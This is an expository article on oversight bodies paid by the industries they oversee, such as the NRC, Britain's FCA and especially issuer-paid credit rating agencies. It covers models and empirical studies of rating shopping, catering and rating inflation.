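# Oversight bodies funded or staffed by the industry they oversee

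## How industries come to pay for and staff their overseers

Many of the bodies that oversee an industry get their money, their staff, or both from it, on terms that vary widely. A company that wants to sell a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates the bond's risk, and if it dislikes the rating, it can use another agency for its next bond. A company that runs a nuclear reactor in the United States cannot choose its regulator. It must pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. The annual fee for 2026 is $5.554 million per reactor, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

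An overseer is any public or private body that rates, audits, inspects, certifies or regulates others, and an overseen entity is the firm or organization it checks. An overseer has a conflict of interest when it owes the public an honest judgment but stands to gain from giving a different one. Capture occurs when an overseer's decisions persistently favor the interests of those it oversees over the public's. An overseer may have a conflict of interest for decades without it affecting a decision, so capture has to be shown separately.

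Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, count a tilt toward industry as capture only if the industry intended it and acted to bring it about. A looser definition that doesn't require intent is more useful for questions of funding, since a fee might tilt an overseer that no firm set out to influence. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. They also ask anyone who alleges capture to state what the public interest required, because otherwise there is nothing to measure the tilt against. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested statutes passed by Congress as one possible standard. Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, classes bribes and promises of a later job as corruption rather than capture.

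### Five questions about any arrangement

The bare fact that an industry pays its overseer leaves most of the arrangement open. Five questions fill it in:

1. Who sets the amount?
2. Who chooses the overseer?
3. Can the payer leave?
4. Does payment depend on the finding?
5. Who supplies the staff?

Whoever sets the fees also strongly influences how much oversight gets done. In the United States, Congress decides by statute how much of the power to set fees it keeps and how much it gives to the agency, according to *Federal User Fees* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Practice varies in other countries. The OECD's *Financial resources* reports a 2021 survey of economic regulators, which oversee energy, water, transport and similar sectors. Of those funded wholly or partly by fees, 43% set the fee level themselves, 45%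 propose it to a parliament or ministry, and 12% have no direct part in it. The OECD advises against letting a regulator set its own fees without outside oversight, and it also sees a problem when a minister sets them while the state owns companies in the sector. In the United States, drug companies negotiate their fees with the agency that reviews their products.

An entity that can choose its overseer can usually also exit, meaning it can stop paying that overseer and move to another, or to none. The bond issuer can choose and exit, but the reactor operator can do neither, short of shutting the reactor down. Even then, a plant in decommissioning owes the NRC $325,000 a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* distinguishes charges that follow from a voluntary choice, such as the entry fee to a national park, from taxes, which the state compels people to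 pay. By this test, the reactor fee is more like a tax on running a reactor, despite its name.

It can be hard to tell whether an overseer's pay depends on its findings. The Academy for Educational Development's *Fiscal Autonomy Review* (2013), a study of how energy regulators are funded, holds that a funding scheme favors independence if the money arrives regardless of what the regulator decides. A contract can formally meet that test even when future work depends on the finding. A rating agency, for example, may charge the same price for a good grade as for a bad one, but still expect to lose the next job if it gives a bad one. SEC (2025), a report on rating agencies by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes this conflict, in which an agency may rate a bond higher than it deserves in order to keep the issuer as a client.

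An industry can also support its overseer through staffing, though this support seldom appears in a budget. An overseer may recruit from the industry, lose people to it, or rely on employees paid by the firms it oversees. CommBox's *Being an Independent Regulator*, a summary of earlier OECD findings, reports that more than half of the regulators surveyed put no restrictions on where their professional staff work before or after their service.

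### Why industries pay

There are respectable reasons for industries to fund and staff their overseers, and most have nothing to do with weakening oversight. The oldest is the principle that the beneficiary pays. In its 2008 guide to designing fees, GAO advises that how much a program benefits its users relative to the general public should, in theory, guide how much of the cost users pay. This principle fits park entrance fees better than charges for reactor inspections. A reactor operator does gain a license it can earn money with, but the people who benefit most from a careful inspection live downwind and aren't charged for it. A more natural reason to charge the operator is that its business creates the need for inspection.

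Another reason to charge industry is that fees can provide steady income. Many agencies collect from a whole industry at regular intervals, which GAO notes can give them a stable stream of revenue. Regulators that depend on the national budget told the OECD that they worry about governments moving the funds to other bodies or emergencies. Regulators funded by fees still face uncertainty, and they named a downturn in their own sector as the main threat to their income.

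Industry funding also spares taxpayers the cost, and the sums are large enough for legislators to notice. Some individual regulatory fees in the United States bring in more than $1 billion a year. Industry is a source of expert staff too, since the people who understand a complicated product best tend to work for the firms that make it. According to the OECD, many regulators report trouble hiring well-qualified people for certain positions. An overseer that refused all help from industry might stay independent but no longer understand what it was inspecting.

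Together, these reasons have made industry funding normal. Of the 57 regulators in the OECD's 2021 survey, half relied on fees alone, 28% on the national budget alone, and 22% on both.

The standard worry is that an overseer will go easy on those who pay it, even if nobody makes a threat. Managers know where the budget comes from and would like it to grow. Over time, they may come to treat the payers as customers whose complaints count for more than those of a public that rarely complains. GAO's *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015) raises the milder problem that an agency may appear to favor a business because of the fees it pays, whatever the agency's motives. The worry about leniency is reasonable, but money can buy leniency only if the payer can give more of it or withhold some, and many payers can do neither.

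### Six forms of funding

The forms below differ mainly in how much of that power they leave with the payer. Real overseers often combine several of them.

| Form | How it reaches the overseer | Example | What exit would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | The legislature votes money from general revenue | The $152.6 million of the NRC's 2026 budget that the law exempts from fee recovery | Does not arise, as the overseen entity pays nothing directly |
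| Compulsory levy | The law obliges every firm in the industry to pay, whatever the overseer finds | Annual fees to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority | Giving up the regulated business |
| Negotiated user fee | Industry and agency agree on terms, and the legislature enacts them | Drug companies' fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Staying out of the US drug market |
| Membership dues | Firms pay a private body that has legal power over its members | Brokerages' payments to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | In most cases, leaving the brokerage business |
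| Client fee | The overseen entity hires an overseer and pays it | A bond issuer's payment to a rating agency | Hiring a competitor |
| In-kind staff | The firm pays employees who do part of the overseer's work | Boeing employees who approve aircraft designs for the US aviation regulator | The regulator would have to take the work back |

### Two regulators that live on compulsory fees

Congress makes the nuclear industry pay most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) budget while leaving each firm with little influence over the agency. The NRC's budget for fiscal 2026 is $971.5 million. By law, it must recover about 100% of its budget from applicants and license holders, after subtracting the cost of certain activities. These exclusions total $152.6 million and include homeland security work, international activities and fee exemptions for nonprofit universities. After small billing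 adjustments, the industry must pay $818.8 million.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills firms $337 per staff hour for specific work, such as reviewing a license application or carrying out an inspection, and expects to collect $188.2 million from these service fees. Annual fees make up the other $630.6 million. To set the annual fee for power reactors, the commission starts with the $682.4 million it budgets for overseeing them, subtracts the $158.6 million it expects to bill for specific work, makes a few minor adjustments, and divides the resulting $527.6 million by 95 reactors. The fee comes to $5.554 million per reactor, or $5.879 million for an operator that also pays the charge for spent fuel storage and decommissioning.

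This arithmetic matters for the worry about leniency because the NRC would not lose $5.554 million if it ordered one reactor to close for good. It would divide the same total among the remaining 94 reactors, and each would owe about $59,000 more. An operator that threatened to stop paying would therefore be threatening to raise its competitors' fees. The Palisades plant had the opposite effect this year, when it returned to operating status and took up a share of the cost. The NRC's hourly rate rose from $318 to $337, mainly because the agency expected to have about 121 fewer staff in direct program work, mostly through resignations, which left fewer hours to cover its overheads.

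The industry as a whole is in a different position, because Congress and the president can change the terms. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 entitles applicants for advanced reactors to a reduced hourly rate, now $154. An executive order of May 2025 called for fixed deadlines on the NRC's decisions and for caps on service fees to enforce them, and the NRC introduced the caps in its 2026 fee rule. Payment still does not depend on what the NRC decides, but the agency can no longer charge an applicant for hours beyond the cap if a review runs long.

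Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, depends on fees from those firms in much the same way, but it has more say over the amount. Its budget for 2026/27 is £788.9 million (FCA, 2026). The FCA divides this among groups of firms in similar lines of business, and within most groups larger firms pay more, based on measures such as income or deposits. Most authorized firms pay at least £2,200. Twelve credit rating agencies, which are themselves funded by fees from their clients, together owe about £1.5 million under this compulsory levy.

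The FCA consults the industry each year before it sets the rates, which gives firms some influence, at least over how the costs are divided among them. This time it received nine responses. One trade body asked it to postpone a rise in minimum fees and cover the gap from reserves, and the FCA refused. Another asked why firms that distribute general insurance should help pay for a project on financial advice, and the FCA agreed that they should not.

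The FCA uses the fines it retains to lower the industry's bill, so collecting more in fines doesn't add to its budget. An overseer that kept its fines as extra income would have a reason to punish too much, a bias that gets less attention than leniency. The FCA applied £72.4 million of penalties retained from the previous year, which reduced the total firms owe to £716.5 million. Portfolio managers as a group received a rebate of 28.8%.

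### The trouble with comparing overseers

Comparing the leniency of overseers with different sources of money doesn't isolate the effect of funding, because hardly anyone assigns funding at random. Legislatures tend to charge fees where the payers are few, solvent and easy to find, and to use general revenue elsewhere. Private client fees arise in markets where the overseer began as a seller of opinions. Overseers with different funding therefore also differ in the industries they oversee, the kinds of mistake they make and their legal powers; for example, the NRC can shut down a reactor, but a rating agency can only publish an opinion.

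In the OECD survey, funding from the national budget is most common among transport regulators, and 35% of transport regulators said they had lacked the money to carry out all their duties over the previous five years, against 8% of energy regulators. This does not show that budget funding causes shortfalls. The survey went out in January 2021, when the pandemic had sharply reduced train and air travel, which may explain part of the gap. The OECD also cautions that its correlations between funding and outcomes are not evidence of cause.

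Political power is a confounder that is harder to rule out. An industry with enough influence to get the funding arrangement it wants may also have enough to get lenient treatment directly, in which case the arrangement and the leniency would appear together even if the money had no effect. Plausible stories are easily mistaken for evidence here. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the industry's new federal regulator, because with age it would come to see things the railroads' way. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of early capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only one interested observer's prediction and gives no direct evidence of what the commission went on to do.

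Better evidence requires comparing different payment arrangements within the same industry. Researchers can study the same overseer before and after it begins to charge, or compare two overseers that judge the same firm but have different sources of funding. The best option is to persuade a government to assign the payment arrangement at random, which has happened very rarely.

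## How letting issuers choose their rating agency inflates ratings

Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors for about sixty years, but since about 1970 they have mostly charged the borrowers they rate.

A credit rating is a letter grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) uses a scale from AAA down to D, for default, and each step, such as from A+ to A, is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB- or higher are investment grade, and those rated lower are speculative.

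Investors use ratings because few can study thousands of bonds themselves. Lenders also write ratings into contracts. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana give the example of a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005. Disney would pay 0.115 percentage points over a benchmark interest rate if S&P rated it AA- or better, and 0.30 points over if S&P rated it BBB- or worse.

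Regulation makes some ratings necessary. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) explains that banks and insurers typically have to hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings, and that mutual funds and pension funds often face limits on speculative ones. An issuer without a good rating therefore loses many potential buyers, whatever they think of its finances. In 1975 the SEC created a category of agencies, called nationally recognized statistical rating organizations, whose ratings count under its rules. Bank and insurance regulators adopted the category too, and according to White (2007) it became a barrier to entry that protected the agencies already in it.

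After the SEC officially recognized the Canadian rating agency DBRS in 2003, borrowing costs fell for issuers that DBRS already rated higher than Moody's and S&P did, but did not change for issuers it rated the same or lower. Kisgen and Strahan, whose study Bae and colleagues review, take this as a sign that regulation lowered the costs, since a better reputation for DBRS should have given its low ratings more weight as well.

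### Why agencies began to charge issuers

According to Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, agencies began selling ratings to investors in 1909 and switched to charging issuers in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The usual explanation for the switch is free-riding. A subscriber could photocopy a rating for others, and non-subscribers could learn something from the prices subscribers paid for securities. An agency that charges the issuer can publish its rating to everyone and still earn its fee. It can also ask the issuer for confidential information. Bush notes that before 1970, ratings predicted no better than other measures, because every analyst worked from the same public facts.

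Another explanation is that issuers became more willing to pay for ratings. In 1970 the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt and defaulted on its commercial paper, short-term corporate debt that investors had thought nearly riskless. Sound companies then had a reason to pay for proof that they could repay their debts. Regulatory demand probably contributed too, but it doesn't explain the timing of the switch by itself. American bank regulators had tied banks' bond holdings to ratings since the 1930s, and the SEC created its category of recognized agencies only after the switch. Regulatory demand may better explain why the arrangement lasted. By 2011, issuer-paid agencies accounted for 99% of the outstanding ratings from recognized agencies.

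Charging issuers may have the further benefit of motivating managers. In the model in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026), investors pay for information about a firm's underlying condition because it helps them trade, while the firm pays for a rating that also reflects how hard its managers work. Because this rating moves market prices, it gives the managers a reason to work harder.

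### How an issuer buys a rating

A company that wants to sell a bond first shows its accounts and plans to one or more rating agencies. Their analysts form a preliminary view, and the company learns roughly what rating to expect. It can then walk away at little cost, and investors may never find out that it asked. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged in 2008 that there was a lot of shopping for ratings, and that the market could not tell which agencies had looked at a deal but not been hired to rate it.

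If the company stays, it can argue its case or supply more information. Issuers of structured products, which are securities backed by a pool of loans, can also change what they are selling. They divide the pool's payments into slices called tranches, and the senior tranche is paid first. An issuer that learns its senior tranche will miss the top grade can add protection until it qualifies. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, treat this as another form of rating shopping, and in their model the issuer adds only the minimum protection needed.

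The issuer then hires an agency, whose rating committee decides the rating. Agencies have list prices but may renegotiate them with regular customers. They charge a fee when the bond is issued and another each year until it matures. The issuer has a second chance to leave before the rating is published, and the agency loses more if it leaves then, because the work is already done. SEC staff reported in 2008 that an agency typically receives its fee only if it issues the rating.

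Once a rating is public, the borrower finds it harder to leave the agency, because investors would notice if the rating disappeared. The agency also monitors the borrower and can lower the rating. Moody's sometimes announces that it is considering a downgrade, which gives the borrower time to repair its finances. Between 1992 and 2014, it confirmed the rating in 27% of these cases, after an average of 142 days, and downgraded the borrower in the other 73%. A borrower that resents a downgrade can still take its next bond to another agency.

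If an issuer declines to hire an agency, the agency can still publish an unsolicited rating. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) show in a model that unfavorable unsolicited ratings let agencies charge more, because issuers pay to avoid them. In the model, these ratings also improve an agency's reputation by showing investors that it is willing to be harsh. Bolton and colleagues leave unsolicited ratings out of their model on the grounds that such ratings are extremely rare.

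### Shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest

Shopping and catering both produce ratings that are too high. An issuer shops when it asks several agencies for a rating and publishes only the most favorable. An agency caters when it knowingly shades its judgment to please the issuer. Herpfer and Maturana find that agencies are slower to downgrade a client when the downgrade would raise its interest costs. They also point out that shopping can inflate ratings through ordinary errors in the rating process, even if no agency favors the issuer.

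To calculate how large the effect can be, suppose each agency's rating equals the bond's true grade plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch. The issuer sees every rating for free and publishes the highest.

With two agencies, the higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. Neither agency is biased, so the average isn't either, and all the inflation comes from the gap. The difference between the two agencies' errors has a standard deviation of √2 notches, which makes the average gap 2/√π, or about 1.13 notches. The higher rating is therefore inflated by about 0.56 notch on average. With three agencies, the average inflation in the highest rating is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85 notch.

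The least realistic of these assumptions is that the agencies' errors are independent. Agencies study the same borrower, often with similar data and models, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two agencies' errors is r, the inflation is √(1 − r) times what it would be if the errors were independent.

| Ratings the issuer chooses from | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
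|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 notch | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 notch | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.03 notches | 0.73 | 0.33 |

When agencies' errors are highly correlated, an issuer gains almost nothing by shopping for ratings, but a second rating also seldom catches a mistake in the first. The gain also depends on how many ratings the issuer must publish. An issuer that asks three agencies and must publish two ratings gains 0.42 of a notch on average, while one that must publish all three gains nothing.

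Investors who know that an issuer chose the better of two ratings can subtract 0.56 notch and be right on average. But they rarely know how many agencies the issuer asked. If they assume two and the issuer asked three, they still overrate the bond by 0.28 notch. If the issuer asked only one, they underrate it. Discounting also can't recover the information in the rating the issuer discarded, so the better of two ratings, after the subtraction, has a typical error of 0.83 notch, compared with 0.71 for the average of both. Capital rules don't include any such discount, so a bank holding the bond gets the full benefit of the inflated rating.

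Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Skreta and Veldkamp, who published their model of shopping in 2009, attribute the change to assets becoming more complex, since the incentive to shop had existed for decades. In their model, agencies are unbiased, but issuers can shop and investors fail to allow for it. Agencies nearly agree about a simple asset, so the issuer has little to choose from, but their opinions vary more about a complex one. In the calculation above, doubling the standard deviation of the agencies' opinions to two notches also doubles the inflation when an issuer chooses between two ratings, bringing it to 1.13 notches.

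The model therefore predicts more inflation in structured products than in plain corporate bonds, even if the agencies are equally honest about both. This prediction is hard to test directly because researchers cannot see the ratings that issuers requested but didn't use.

### When catering pays

In Bolton and colleagues' model, rating agencies can lie. An investment is good or bad with equal probability, and the agency gets a private signal that is correct with probability e. It has already posted its fee, f, which is the same whatever it reports. But the issuer won't buy a report that the investment is bad, since publishing it would only lower the investment's price, so the agency earns f only by reporting "good".

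What holds it back is V, the value of its future business. Investors stop listening to an agency they catch lying, but they can catch it only after a default. A bad investment defaults with probability p. An agency that gets a bad signal and reports "good" anyway therefore runs a risk of p × e of losing V, and it inflates the rating when

f > p × e × V.

If a rating agency's signals about investment quality are right 80% of the time and 25% of bad investments default, the agency profits from lying when its fee exceeds 20% of the value of all its future business. In a boom in which only 5% of bad investments default, that threshold falls to 4%.

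In the model, issuers will pay more for a good rating when a larger share of investors are trusting and take every rating at face value. Sophisticated investors know the agency's incentives and ignore a good rating from an agency that would give one regardless. Bolton and colleagues predict the most rating inflation in booms, when investors check less and defaults are few. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of an agency's reputation also varies with fee income and with the competition to hire analysts.

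This model may make agencies look better than real ones because it assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. In practice an agency can usually plead that its own model was wrong, which lowers the chance of punishment and makes lying more attractive.

Agencies have long replied that their reputation is too valuable to risk. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examine this defense in a model with a single agency whose reputation depends on its record. They find that the defense holds only if a large enough fraction of the agency's income comes from sources other than complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings with certainty. Investors still believe inflated ratings from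 an agency with a good reputation, so the agency may build its reputation through accurate ratings and then exploit it. If the model is right, a long record of accuracy is weak evidence that an agency will be accurate in a new and lucrative line of business.

Naive investors matter less in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, by Opp, Opp and Harris. In their model, a rating both informs investors and determines how regulators treat the institutions that hold the bond. A bank may pay extra for an AAA bond because the rules let it hold less capital against it, even if the bank knows the rating is a poor guide to risk. A small regulatory advantage can make ratings more or less informative, but if the advantage is large enough, the agency earns more by giving out high ratings than by paying for careful analysis. In either case, the rules increase the volume of highly rated securities.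 Teaching investors to distrust ratings would not cure this kind of inflation, because buyers want the high rating for its legal effect.

### Why more competition can make ratings worse

In most markets, customers who can switch sellers push quality up, because they suffer when quality is poor. But a bond issuer wants a high grade, and the investors who need an accurate one have no part in the contract. Another agency in the market gives the issuer one more opinion to choose from and makes its threat to switch more credible.

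Bolton and colleagues find that one truthful agency serves the market better than two, even though two ratings contain more information. When two agencies disagree, the issuer can publish the good report, hide the bad one, and set a high price aimed at trusting investors. Sophisticated investors then don't buy, although they would have at a fair price.

Competition does better in one case, when two agencies would report truthfully but a single agency would inflate. This can happen because a second good report adds less value than the first, so competing agencies earn lower fees and gain less from each lie. But lower fees also make future business less valuable, so agencies are less afraid of losing it. In a two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out, so an agency inflates under the same conditions with or without a competitor. The two markets then differ only in the harm caused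 by issuers shopping for ratings.

The comparison doesn't count high fees against monopoly, because it treats fees as a transfer between the parties. It also takes the accuracy of each agency's analysis as given, so agencies can't compete by doing better research. Bolton and colleagues do not conclude that a monopoly is the best available arrangement. In their model, if issuers had to buy ratings from both agencies, they could no longer hide a bad rating, and each agency would earn its fee whatever it reported. Ratings shopping and inflation would both disappear, even though issuers would still pay for the ratings.

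## Evidence that payment by issuers changes credit ratings

Between 1970 and July 1974, Moody's charged issuers for its ratings while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general change in the economy can't explain why the difference disappeared, because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

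S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.10 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. If it had relaxed its standards for all bonds, the other bonds' ratings should have risen too.

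The study's main weaknesses are that it covers only one agency's switch to charging issuers and that a higher rating can also be more accurate. According to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), agencies became better and faster at predicting default after they began charging issuers, compared with agencies that still charged investors. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, when it had less access to issuers' confidential information. The evidence that payment changed ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them worse.

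### Agencies that overrode their own models

Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), structured products backed by a pool of bonds, loans or other debts, allow a more direct check on accuracy. An agency's model calculates how much of the deal can safely go into the AAA tranche. The issuer wants that tranche to be large because investors accept a lower return on it. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the AAA tranche size implied by one leading agency's model with the size the agency approved for each of 916 CDOs.

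In their 2009 draft, which covers deals from 1997 to 2007, Griffin and Tang found that the agency made the AAA tranche larger than its model allowed in 84% of cases. On average, it added 12.1 percentage points of the deal to the tranche. The adjustments were largest for the weakest deals. In the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, the model allowed 42.6% of the deal to be rated AAA, and the agency added 26.8 points. In the top fifth, it added almost nothing. Neither the CDO manager's experience nor extra protection such as insurance explained the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades.

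The study has no comparison group of CDOs rated by an agency that issuers did not pay, so analysts might have made the same adjustments without pressure from clients. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, come closer to isolating the incentive by comparing two departments of the same agency. The department that rated new deals made more favorable assumptions than the department that monitored existing ones. CDOs given the more favorable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later.

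*Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. This is evidence that shopping alone does not explain the inflated ratings. If it did, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer, since their issuers had not hidden a bad opinion given by either agency. Agencies also adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions.

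*When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) examines whether any agency, however honest, had enough information to rate structured products as precisely as the AAA grade required. Too little information could explain some of the failures, but not why an agency departed from its own model mostly in the issuer's favor.

### Fitch's expansion

If agencies fear losing clients, ratings should become more lenient when issuers have another agency to turn to. Becker and Milbourn tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), using the growth of Fitch, the third large agency. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most of transport.

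Where Fitch gained market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became a poorer guide to bond yields and defaults. In one specification, firms with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

However, Fitch did not expand at random, and may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its share and an industry's profits or demand for debt, and accounting ratios predicted default just as well where Fitch's share was high. But Bae, Kang and Wang reported in 2015 that the result is sensitive to controls for industry characteristics. The result is therefore weaker evidence than studies that compare ratings of the same borrower.

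### Indian issuers that bought other services

In 2010, India's securities regulator made rating agencies disclose which issuers also bought other services from them, such as risk-management advice. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) combined these disclosures with ratings of 7,083 firms from 2010 to 2015. Of these firms, 473 bought other services at some point.

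Firms that bought services from a rating agency had ratings about three notches higher than other firms in the same industry. Most of that gap arose because large and profitable firms were more likely to buy. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year. Agencies that sold services to the firm rated it 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not, a gap that differences between firms cannot explain.

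The ratings also rose with the amount paid. Baghai and Becker estimate that doubling the fee raises a rating by about 0.4 notch, but that seems too high for a typical client. They measure payment as the natural logarithm of one plus the amount in millions of rupees. Doubling the median payment of 0.52 million rupees (less than $8,000) raises this measure by only 0.29. By their strictest estimate, that corresponds to about a tenth of a notch.

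The gap was larger for issuers that stood to gain more from a better rating. When another agency had rated issuers just below AA- or BBB-, two cutoffs that matter for regulation and contracts, the agency selling them services rated them about 0.85 notch higher. Baghai and Becker advise caution about this figure because they selected these issuers partly by rating.

Firms that bought services from their rating agency were about one percentage point more likely to default within a year than others with the same rating, against an average default rate of 3.8%. They should have defaulted less often if the agency had rated them higher because advising them revealed strengths its competitors missed. Default risk also rose with the amount paid in most tests, but not in the strictest one, which compared firms given the same rating by the same agency in the same year. Among speculative-grade firms,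 those that bought services were about 12 percentage points more likely to default, but this estimate is based on fewer than 50 observations of such buyers.

Baghai and Becker can't tell whether agencies favored their clients or clients learned how to get better results from the agencies' models. They also compare only agencies that were paid by issuers, so they can't detect any inflation common to all of them. And they measure the effect of consulting fees, which may differ from that of rating fees. They cite a study by Butler and Cornaggia, who found no significant link between the rating fee and the rating in a small sample of American bonds, though the estimates were imprecise.

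### Loans whose interest depends on the rating

The loans that Herpfer and Maturana studied show what a downgrade would cost the agency's client. Under Disney's 2005 credit line, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, because both grades carried a margin of 0.13 percentage points over the benchmark. A further downgrade to A- would have raised the margin to 0.14 points, costing Disney about $225,000 more a year if it had borrowed the full amount. An agency that ignored its client's interests would be no more reluctant to make the second downgrade than the first.

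Herpfer and Maturana followed 1,988 loans made to 510 borrowers from 2000 to 2016. In an average quarter, a borrower had a 2.57% chance of a downgrade. When a downgrade would have added one standard deviation more to the loan's interest rate, or about 0.12 percentage points, that chance was 0.67 points lower, a reduction of 26%, and downgrades came 155 days later. The reduction in that chance was about twice as large, at 1.43 points, when they compared different quarters of the same loan.

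Ratings shopping can't easily explain this result, because the borrower had already chosen its agency and agreed to the loan terms. Agencies were also more reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate, and when the client was likely to bring them more business. When a loan's interest depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings, a steeper penalty did not make a downgrade less likely.

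Herpfer and Maturana tested another possible explanation, that managers who expected good news accepted loans with steeper penalties. The effect remained when they left out the first two years of each loan, when such inside knowledge should matter most. They also found no sign that firms with steeper penalties did better later, or that they avoided downgrades by borrowing less.

Borrowers with more to lose might instead have hidden bad news from the agencies. To test this, Herpfer and Maturana used the collapse in commodity prices in 2014 and 2015, when everyone could see that oil and mining companies were in trouble. Agencies still mostly downgraded the companies for which a downgrade would cost little. The design is persuasive, but the test rests on only 16 downgrades.

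The evidence that the ratings became inaccurate is weaker. Firms for which a downgrade would be costly were closer to default than others with the same rating, but the difference was statistically significant only when Herpfer and Maturana compared firms in the same industry and year. The banks that made the loans seem to have known about the problem, since they charged a margin about 6% higher when the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. Investors who bought the loans later appear to have demanded less compensation, though this evidence comes from only 75 loans.

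In February 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle US Department of Justice claims over its ratings of structured products before the financial crisis, and it renewed its commitment to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found that S&P's reluctance to make costly downgrades did not weaken afterward. Their data ended before Moody's settled for $864 million in January 2017. With few downgrades and less than two years of data after S&P's settlement, they could have missed a modest improvement, but they also found no sign of a change after the financial crisis itself.

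### What issuer-paid ratings still get right

Biased ratings can still be useful. In Baghai and Becker's Indian data, no issuer rated AAA or AA defaulted in the following year. The default rate was 0.8% for issuers rated A, 2.3% for BBB, 5.4% for BB, 13.5% for B and 27% for C. A bias of 0.3 notch does little to change that order. The bias matters more to an issuer just below a regulatory cutoff, and to anyone who needs a grade to mean the same thing from year to year.

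The evidence also partly supports the agencies' claim that they protect their reputations. Becker and Milbourn suggest that S&P and Moody's took more care when they expected large future profits, and that Fitch's growth reduced those profits. If that is right, concern for reputation improves ratings but weakens as competition grows.

### Investor-paid agencies have their own conflicts

Charging investors for ratings removes the issuer's influence, but an investor may also want a particular rating. The main test case has been Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency that built its business on selling ratings to investors. Bruno and colleagues, whose work Fazeli reviews, found that Egan-Jones reacted faster than Moody's to changes in the economy and responded more evenly to good and bad news.

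Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found a different kind of bias. Insurers want bonds that pay high interest and have good ratings. At the time, they needed $1.30 of capital for every $100 of bonds in the BBB range, but $4.60 in the BB range. In data from 2013 to 2015, Egan-Jones, unlike Moody's, gave better ratings to bonds with higher yields than to otherwise similar bonds, especially near the investment-grade cutoff. The main weakness is that yields may reflect something Egan-Jones considered but the study did not, such as a risk the agency thought investors had exaggerated.

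An investor that already owns a bond may also want a rating that suits its position. The SEC penalized Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it did not know what its clients owned. Jollineau and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether such knowledge affects ratings (summarized in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Participants shaded their ratings toward their clients' positions, whether the rated company was high-risk or low-risk. They did so less when the company had sophisticated investors who were likely to scrutinize the rating. An experiment can show that the temptation exists, but not how strongly it affects an agency with a reputation to lose.

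### Private ratings for insurers

Some of the newest evidence comes from private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors. American insurers increasingly use them for private credit, meaning loans and bonds that do not trade on public markets. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state insurance regulators coordinate, converts a recognized agency's rating into the grade that determines how much capital an insurer must hold. A high rating can therefore benefit both the borrower and the insurer, and outsiders cannot challenge it because they cannot see it.

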